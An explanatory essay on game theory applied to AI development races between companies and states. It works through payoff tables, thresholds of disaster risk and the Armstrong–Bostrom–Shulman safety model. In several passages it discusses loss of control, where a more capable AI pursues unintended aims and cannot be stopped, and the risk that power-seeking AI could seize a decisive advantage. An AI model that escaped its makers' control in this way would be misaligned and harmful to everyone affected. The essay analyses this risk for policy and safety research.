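# AI development races: the game theory, the "others will build it anyway" argument, and what the public makes of them

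## What an AI race is, and the game theory needed to describe it

An AI race is a situation in which developers of advanced artificial intelligence go faster than they otherwise would because each gains from being ahead of the others. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, above all the United States and China. They compete at the frontier, which means the capability of the most advanced systems at a given time. A monopolist in a hurry is not in a race, because rivals must be part of the reason for the speed. Some definitions also include the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts in successive rounds, describes developers or "state-like actors" who rush systems out for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. It helps to keep racing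 and danger separate, because whether hurry reduces safety, and by how much, should follow from a model's assumptions rather than from the definition of a race.

For a company the prize is mostly money. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms whose profits at each moment rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. A firm that stands still while its rival advances therefore loses profit, even though its product is as good as before. Companies fear this loss, and Fudenberg and Koh see that fear as an obstacle to the slowdown that several heads of AI companies called for in 2026.

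Between states the stakes are power and security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before they argue against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and they find four assumptions behind the wish to build it first:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
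- Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over everyone else.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing already, or probably will.

Under the second assumption, the race has a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that without one there is competition but no race, just as there is no GDP race.

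The most common American fear is that an authoritarian state would use such an advantage to dominate the world permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both linked a more democratic future to democracies getting there first, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It is less clear whether China is running the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem set on being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But a government that doesn't want to rule the world may still hurry to stop a rival from doing so, and then its beliefs about the rival matter as much as the rival's actions.

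### Players, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, and it can include anything the player cares about, not just money. A payoff table lists each player's payoff for every combination of choices.

The best-known table comes from Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who tried the game on two colleagues in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. Anatol Rapoport tells the story with numbers in his own *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Police have found stolen goods in the homes of two men, which is enough to convict them of possession but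 not of burglary. The prosecutor makes both men the same offer in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year for possession. If both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves the full five years for burglary.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 1 year, B: 1 year | A: 5 years, B: 0 |
| **A confesses** | A: 0, B: 5 years | A: 3 years, B: 3 years |

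A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the other player does. A's best reply is to confess whether B stays silent or confesses, because A goes free instead of serving one year in the first case and serves three years instead of five in the second. A choice that is best whatever the others choose is a dominant strategy, and confessing is dominant for both men. Both confessing is also an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Both men would prefer one year each to three years each, but neither can bring that about alone.

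Talking it over does not obviously help. As Rapoport points out, two prisoners who promise each other silence face the same payoffs when they decide whether to keep the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires each prisoner to know only his own payoffs, so neither needs to know anything about the other's character or wishes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and both rank the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD. Each player's own move is written first, so DC means that the player defects while the other cooperates. If the game is played only once, this ranking makes defecting the better choice whatever the other player does, regardless of the size of the gaps between the payoffs.

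### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Small changes in how the players rank the outcomes produce quite different games. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) uses these games to explain why states sometimes cooperate with no authority above them.

In the stag hunt, a group can trap a stag if everyone keeps their place, but if anyone leaves to chase a passing rabbit, the stag escapes. Each hunter's ranking is CC > DC > DD > CD, so it is best to cooperate if the others cooperate and to defect if they defect. The game has two equilibria, one where everyone hunts the stag and one where everyone chases rabbits, and which one the hunters reach depends on what they expect of one another.

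In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver's ranking is DC > CC > CD > DD, where D means driving on, C means swerving, and the driver's own move comes first. Each wants to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will not. In either equilibrium one driver swerves and the other drives on, so both have a motive to look reckless.

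Deadlock is a game in which at least one player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the symmetric version, both players rank the outcomes DC > DD > CC > CD, so no agreement to cooperate can benefit both.

Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the two middle outcomes, and in a single round of either game both players defect. An observer who sees two rivals arming cannot tell from that alone whether they are trapped or are getting what they want. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner, who advised colleagues who see conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the rivals failed to realise a common interest.

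The same difficulty arises in sorting descriptions of AI risks by game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match entries from a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model found 604 entries in which several parties make choices that affect one another, and each fitted about three of the six games on average. The instructions favoured generous matching, so that average is probably high. Still, a description in words often doesn't specify how each party ranks the outcomes, which determines which game it is.

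### One round or many

Players can have reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose the two prisoners play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability p of another. Each stays silent until the other confesses, then confesses in every later round. A prisoner who confesses first avoids one year now, but afterwards serves three years per round instead of one. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so confessing adds an expected 2p/(1 − p) years to his later sentences. This exceeds the year he avoids whenever p is above one third. Silence can then be an equilibrium, with no court or contract to enforce it. The mathematician John Nash described this strategy in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft.

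Gentler rules can work too. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programmes that would play each other 200 times. As Rapoport recounts, the winner among the fourteen entries was the simplest, Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It never outscored an opponent in a direct match, but it won on total points because the cleverer programmes lowered one another's scores. It won again against a field of 63.

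Repetition helps only if several conditions hold. The players must not know which round is the last. If they do, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Each must also be able to tell whether the other has cooperated, which may be hard with AI, since Rendall and colleagues describe it as much less easy to count than planes or missiles. And one round must not drastically change the payoffs of the next. Oye's example is the surprise attack, which resembles a game played once because it changes what either side can do afterwards, whereas a yearly military budget resembles a repeated game. A decisive strategic advantage, if AI can confer one, would resemble a surprise attack in this respect. In chicken, repetition can make things worse, because a driver who refuses to swerve today earns a reputation that may force the other to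 swerve tomorrow.

### Two ancestors: arms races and patent races

Models of AI races draw on two older bodies of work, one of which comes from the study of war. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements. The security dilemma is that, under these conditions, steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. A state builds up its defences, its neighbour sees a threat and does the same, and both end up more exposed, though each wanted only to be left alone. Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to work out that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others gains little, mutual cooperation brings large benefits, failure to cooperate is harmful, and each side expects the other to cooperate.

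Rendall and colleagues find the same mechanism in the rivalry over AI. Nobody can measure the balance of capabilities well, so each side may suspect that it is about to fall behind for good, a fear that has led states to preventive war in the past. They consider a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme hard to imagine at present, but more plausible if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A race would in any case add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

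The other ancestor is the economics of invention, where the first to finish gets the patent and the runner-up may get nothing for work that was nearly as good. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled this as a game among identical firms. Each firm's research spending determines its rate of discovery, the actual date is random, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Suppose two firms each have a rate of 0.1 a year. Each wins half the time, and the first discovery takes five years on average. If one firm doubles its rate, the expected wait falls to three years and four months, and that firm's chance of winning rises to two thirds. Society gains only from the earlier date, but the firm also gains the share of the prize it takes from its rival. Loury found that firms therefore spend too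 much on research, and that too many of them enter the race. Adding competitors still brings the invention forward, even though each firm spends less.

In Loury's model, no firm can be ahead, because past research does not improve a firm's present chances. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), let experience accumulate. If research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both persist to the end, even a tiny head start can make the follower give up at once. The follower stays in only if it has some prospect of taking the lead, either through a breakthrough at an intermediate stage or because the leader learns of its progress too late to respond. A lead can therefore end a race as well as drive it, and in several of their examples competition is fiercest between firms that are nearly level.

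### A disaster that strikes winner and loser alike

A firm in a patent race can lose at most the prize and the money it spent. An arms race can end in catastrophe for both sides, but only if someone starts a war. Models of AI races add a disaster that development itself can cause, without any attack, and that harms the winner as much as the loser. People usually have in mind a loss of control, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues aims they did not intend and they cannot stop it. Rendall and colleagues call this the new danger, alongside the familiar ones of being overtaken and of stumbling into war. Its likelihood is disputed. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The game theory requires only that the players give the disaster some weight.

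Modellers usually describe such a risk by a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs if it has not occurred yet. A small hazard can create a large risk if it persists. For example, an old boiler that has a 2 per cent chance of failing each month, if it is still working, has a 0.98^12, or about 78 per cent, chance of lasting a year. Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard depend on how far the AI frontier is ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and it rises at a steady pace. The hazard is positive whenever the frontier is above the threshold and zero otherwise. It can grow with the distance between them, and it continues during a pause because the dangerous systems still exist. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

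An externality is an effect that one party's action has on others and that the party ignores when deciding. The standard example is a shared pasture. Suppose ten herdsmen use it, and each extra cow earns its owner 100 dollars but does 300 dollars of damage to the grass, spread evenly over all ten. The owner bears only 30 dollars of the damage, so he gains 70 dollars by adding a cow. If all ten add one, each earns 100 dollars and loses 300.

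Together, the two concepts define a hazard externality, which is the part of the disaster risk from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer does not take into account. It differs from the incentive to win a prize for arriving first, and a developer could be subject to either without the other. Even a developer that considers the danger can create a hazard externality. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm takes full account of the profits it would itself lose in a disaster, but leaves out its rival's profits and everyone else's losses. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society.

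## When racing is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is another game

People who argue that any developer would lose out by slowing down usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Whether they are right depends on how developers rank the four outcomes, and the ranking depends on how likely a race is to end in disaster.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to race or hold back. Without any danger, each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose each racer adds a probability p of a disaster that takes 20 from both developers' payoffs. Both expected payoffs then fall by 20p if one developer races and by 40p if both do. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

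| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0 − 20p, 4 − 20p |
| **A races** | 4 − 20p, 0 − 20p | 2 − 40p, 2 − 40p |

If B restrains, racing gains A one point but adds an expected loss of 20p, so A races only if p is below 5 per cent. If B races, racing too gains A two points and adds the same expected loss, since A bears the risk from B's racing either way. A then races only if p is below 10 per cent. B faces the same choice, so the game changes at these two thresholds.

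| Risk added by each racer | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 | 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7% | 2.6 | 3 | −0.8 | −1.4 | Stag hunt |
| 12% | 1.6 | 3 | −2.8 | −2.4 | Restraint is dominant |

The thresholds depend on the size of the loss as well as its probability. If a disaster caused a loss of 200 instead of 20, they would be 0.5 and 1 per cent.

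Between the thresholds, A's better choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If A puts that probability at q, it does better to restrain when q is greater than 2 − 20p. For restraint to be the better choice at a risk of 6 per cent, A must be more than 80 per cent sure that B will restrain, but at 9 per cent it need only be more than 20 per cent sure.

Now suppose that being left behind is less painful, so that the lone restrainer gets 1.5 − 20p. If the rival is racing, A gains only half a point by joining in, which is worth the danger only if p is below 2.5 per cent. Racing against a restrained rival is still worthwhile if p is below 5 per cent. The game is therefore chicken between 2.5 and 5 per cent. Above 5 per cent restraint is dominant, and there is no stag hunt at any level of risk. A rising risk leads to a stag hunt if the fear of being left behind is stronger than the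 temptation to take the lead, and to chicken if it is weaker.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects those who have superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't." He also thinks a safety treaty would be unstable, because governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a delay of months could leave them behind for good, and that a rival could easily break out of the agreement.

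*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Aschenbrenner at length, along with another advocate, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so it can keep the peace and still be able to retaliate. For people who fear AGI itself, building it amounts to firing it, so a country that keeps its promise not to build has nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats and succeeds. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent, and considers any treaty almost impossible to enforce.

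People can favor racing without thinking the technology is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum credit them with a serious argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Researchers may need highly capable systems to study, and those systems may do some of the research, in which case slowing the development of the most capable AI would slow safety work too. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a large lead can use part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment, while a country in a close race cannot.

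The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, below one half, of arriving first. Both lose c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if AGI is worth 10 to the first country and 2 to the second, and a slower country still wins 30 per cent of the time, accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. That increase is worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Both countries accelerate if c is below 1.6, and the game becomes a stag hunt if c is higher.

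### How much danger it takes to change the game

In the RAND model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, and restraint never becomes dominant, however great the danger. Abraham and colleagues also dismiss chicken as unrealistic, because under their assumptions it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. In the worked example, the second racer does add danger, which produces chicken without requiring the slower country to be the likely winner.

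Whether a second racer adds danger depends on where the danger comes from. If only the first superintelligence matters, the risk depends mainly on how carefully the winner built it. A second racer adds danger if its pursuit pushes the leader to skimp on safety, as in the contest Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, or if a badly built system can do great harm even when it arrives second.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's system matters and still finds that the race is a stag hunt at fairly modest risks of doom. Let W be the gain from winning safely and D the loss from doom, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. A lone builder does worse than it would under mutual restraint once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99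 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent would be right only if the loss and the gain were equal. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both head AI companies, have publicly put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, but the amount of trust that restraint requires does. Suppose the risk of doom is 20 per cent, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, holding back makes sense only for a player who is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. If defeat is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71 per cent. Ash is therefore wrong about which game it is, but Ash's main worry, the fear of losing, can still be a good reason to race.

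The ratio of D to W is also open to dispute. A reader of the post objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may have an enormous personal stake in getting it quickly. That would raise W, so the leader would accept a higher risk before stopping.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium would serve the interests of two rival states. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave disasters of this magnitude at least a 10 per cent chance. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk, but pausing slows it down. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

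In the most hostile case W is 1, so defeat is worth nothing, and C compares the drop from defeat to disaster with the drop from victory to defeat. Suppose the two states are equally capable, and that racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Their formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
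- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

These figures show how much the decision to race depends on how a government compares disaster with defeat. A government that thinks subjugation is nearly as bad as extinction will race despite a 15 per cent risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning to this effect from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. With W at 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

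Roussel and colleagues also find that greater technological uncertainty favours a pause. In their equations, the variable for this uncertainty controls how much extra speed improves the odds of winning. When racing against a paused rival raises a state's chances only from 50 to 68 per cent, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. This result is plausible, but it concerns how unpredictable the contest is. They describe the variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, although one of the two states always builds it in their model.

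Their model also makes favourable assumptions about a moratorium. Pausing removes all the danger, and one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence. A sceptic could accept every equation and reply that a real pause would make development only a little safer, or that its benefits would disappear once development resumed. Either would weaken the incentive to pause.

### What a lead is worth

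Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing, which are the same as those in the worked example with no danger. They then change one number at a time and ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact size.

| | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
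| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant in the third, but this is true only of strict dominance, since racing still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against one that races. The payoffs form a stag hunt only in the last row. This form of the argument therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation, and anyone who thinks that an agreement with China would achieve little can accept the third row's payoffs but reject the last row's.

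Their own arguments would justify larger changes to the payoffs. They subtract the risks of racing only when both players race, although a lone racer can also lose control. Subtracting anything for that risk would turn the third row into a stag hunt, even without any added benefit from cooperation. If a lead is not decisive, being left behind should also be less harmful. Raising the lone restrainer's payoff above 1 would make restraint the best reply even to a rival that races.

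They have several reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. A very advanced system might overwhelm a rival with only today's technology, but not one a single step behind. A rival can steal the leader's model, and AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined state. It can also sabotage the leader's data centres. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

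People who believe a lead in AI can be decisive usually reply that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would make a lead of months unbridgeable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument but conclude that it is a reason not to race, because it raises the danger as well as the prize. A lead can be decisive only if capabilities jump so fast that nobody has time to catch up or interfere. But such a jump also leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat every army on earth would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.

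They find the same problem with war. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, then China has a reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this:

- China might not grasp what is at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size.
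- China might expect to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a further dilemma. If China can steal the technology, the United States loses its lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to attack. Even winning the race outright could defeat its purpose, because the few people in control of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens and could more easily stage a coup.

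This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because a lead would be decisive, but it does not show that restraint is best. A decisive lead also makes it worse to come second, so the same assumption increases both the danger of racing and the fear of being left behind. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, it will build.

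Rendall and colleagues focus on Aschenbrenner's hope that a leading country could slow down when it mattered. To do so, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety. They wrote in October 2026 that the Trump administration had shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

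The moratorium model partly supports Aschenbrenner. A lead lets its holder be cautious, but the laggard may exploit that caution. Suppose one state would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. In the hostile case above, it pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing against a paused leader, and it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

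### Whether the rival would race anyway

Restraint in a stag hunt requires trust, but Katzke and Futerman believe that very little is enough. They give both players 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so they expect even imperfect inspections to be enough. But the payoffs are illustrative, and in their example of a 10 per cent risk of losing control, the United States would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build. How reliable inspections must be depends on which numbers are closer to reality.

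Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. Arms control often fails because a state that opens its facilities to inspectors reveals other secrets too. They concede that this problem would probably defeat a treaty on AI in general, since military and civilian uses look so alike. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and could keep them separate from the computers that run military systems. Rendall and colleagues, however, expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and Katzke and Futerman admit that such progress would make control harder.

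Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. They say that no rival is certain to race. They also say that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too, because it concludes that it must hurry and that mutual restraint is hopeless, so the belief in a race can be self-fulfilling.

A payoff table has the players choose at the same time, so it leaves out the possibility that one responds to the other's choice, which can matter a great deal. The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma at p = 3 per cent, but suppose B sees A's choice before making its own and always answers racing with racing. A then gets 0.8 by racing. If A restrains itself, it gets 3 if B does the same and −0.6 if B races, so restraint is better for A if B is at least 39 per cent likely to follow suit. But B, with the same payoffs, would gain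 by racing once A had committed to restraint. A can therefore expect B to follow suit only if B sees more danger than A does, or has something to lose later by cheating.

Whether China would respond in this way is partly a factual question. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. An advocate of racing can answer that how a state acts now is weak evidence of what it will do once superintelligence looks close.

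A country could also try to stop its rival from gaining by racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence, which would lower the payoff from racing while others hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but that only the threat of missiles would remain if data centres became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack.

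Rendall and colleagues prefer to start with sharing alignment research, which needs no agreement. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns, as the United States shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Sharing lowers p for everyone, which has no downside if both countries are going to race anyway. But lowering p from 7 to 4 per cent in the worked example turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, so a safety technique that removes only part of the danger could undermine an agreement to hold back.

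### When players disagree about the danger

So far both players have agreed on p. Suppose A puts it at 3 per cent and B at 7 per cent, and each knows the other's view. A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it knows that A will not, so it races too and expects a payoff of −0.8. If B put the risk at 12 per cent, it would hold back anyway, and A would race alone. One optimist is thus enough to prevent mutual restraint, and a sufficiently worried rival falls behind. The more players there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone.

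Two players who agree about the risk may still race if neither knows that the other agrees. Suppose both put p at 8 per cent, so that each needs to be more than 40 per cent sure that the other will hold back. If each thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the other puts the risk below 5 per cent and will therefore race, each is at most 35 per cent sure, and both race. Learning B's true opinion is not enough to stop A from racing. If A thinks B still believes that A will probably race, A will expect B to race and will race too. Abraham and colleagues therefore look for ways to establish common knowledge of the risks, which means that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

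Roussel and colleagues believe that opinion is moving in the right direction. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show that any government considers the drop from defeat to disaster even 1.6 times as great as the drop from victory to defeat, let alone nine times. The trend has also partly reversed. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the Trump administration set out to dismiss federal employees still in their probationary period, a group that included most of those working on AI.

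A developer's statements of concern may not persuade its rival. In the worked example with p at 3 per cent, a racer gets 3.4 if the other side holds back and 0.8 if the other side also races. A developer that intends to race therefore has an incentive to tell its rival that racing is dangerous. The rival knows this, and will learn more from what the developer does with its data centres than from what it says about the risk.

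## How the prize for being first lowers safety

In the games so far, each developer either races or holds back. A developer that races must also choose how careful to be, since more testing gives rivals more time to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that choice, and many later models of AI races build on it.

The race has four steps:

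1. Each of n teams receives a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety.
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

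Safety slows a team down at a fixed rate, with complete safety using up one unit of capability. If µ is large, differences in ability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, but if µ is close to 0, skimping is almost the only way to win.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse the team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

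Enmity (e) is how much worse defeat is than victory, divided by how much worse disaster is than victory. Two bitter rivals therefore have low enmity if they are terrified of a disaster. Roussel and colleagues say their model improves on the earlier one by letting a disaster be far worse than defeat, but the earlier model can express this with a small e. Measured as enmity, their two thresholds for equally matched states are about 0.39 and 0.1, however large the winner's advantage.

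### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the second team must give up more than Δ of safety relative to the leader, so the safest way for it to win is with a level just under s − Δ. That is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore accepts defeat as long as

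(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would lower its own safety to overtake it.

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it lost. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 either way and would no longer gain by undercutting. The leader therefore settles at 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster. With the same lead, the risk is 70 per cent if enmity is 1 and zero if enmity is 0.3.

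In equilibrium, the second team takes few enough precautions to keep the leader under pressure. Its safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes the two scores equal, and the leader wins the tie. At an enmity of 1, the second team takes no precautions at all. Although it never builds a system, its willingness to build a dangerous one determines how dangerous the leader's system is. When the teams are equally capable, so that Δ is 0, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Neither team can prevent this by being careful alone, because it would lose to the other team.

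### More teams and more knowledge

These results apply to a known lead. Before the teams draw their capabilities, the overall risk is an average over all possible leads, and it depends on what the teams will know about themselves and one another.

If no team knows even its own capability, all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also faces an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an average loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), again capped at 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams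 choose complete safety, while five teams choose a level of 0.4.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway and don't want to spoil the victory, while weak teams take more risks.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for the three cases give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
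|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent if µ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent if µ = 6. At µ = 6, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams.

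Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that might be strong or weak has to choose one safety level for both possibilities. Once it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to cut safety, and once two teams learn that they are nearly level, both do. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. When µ is large, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous, because the top two teams are close more often than every team is weak. The reverse can happen when enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row of the table.

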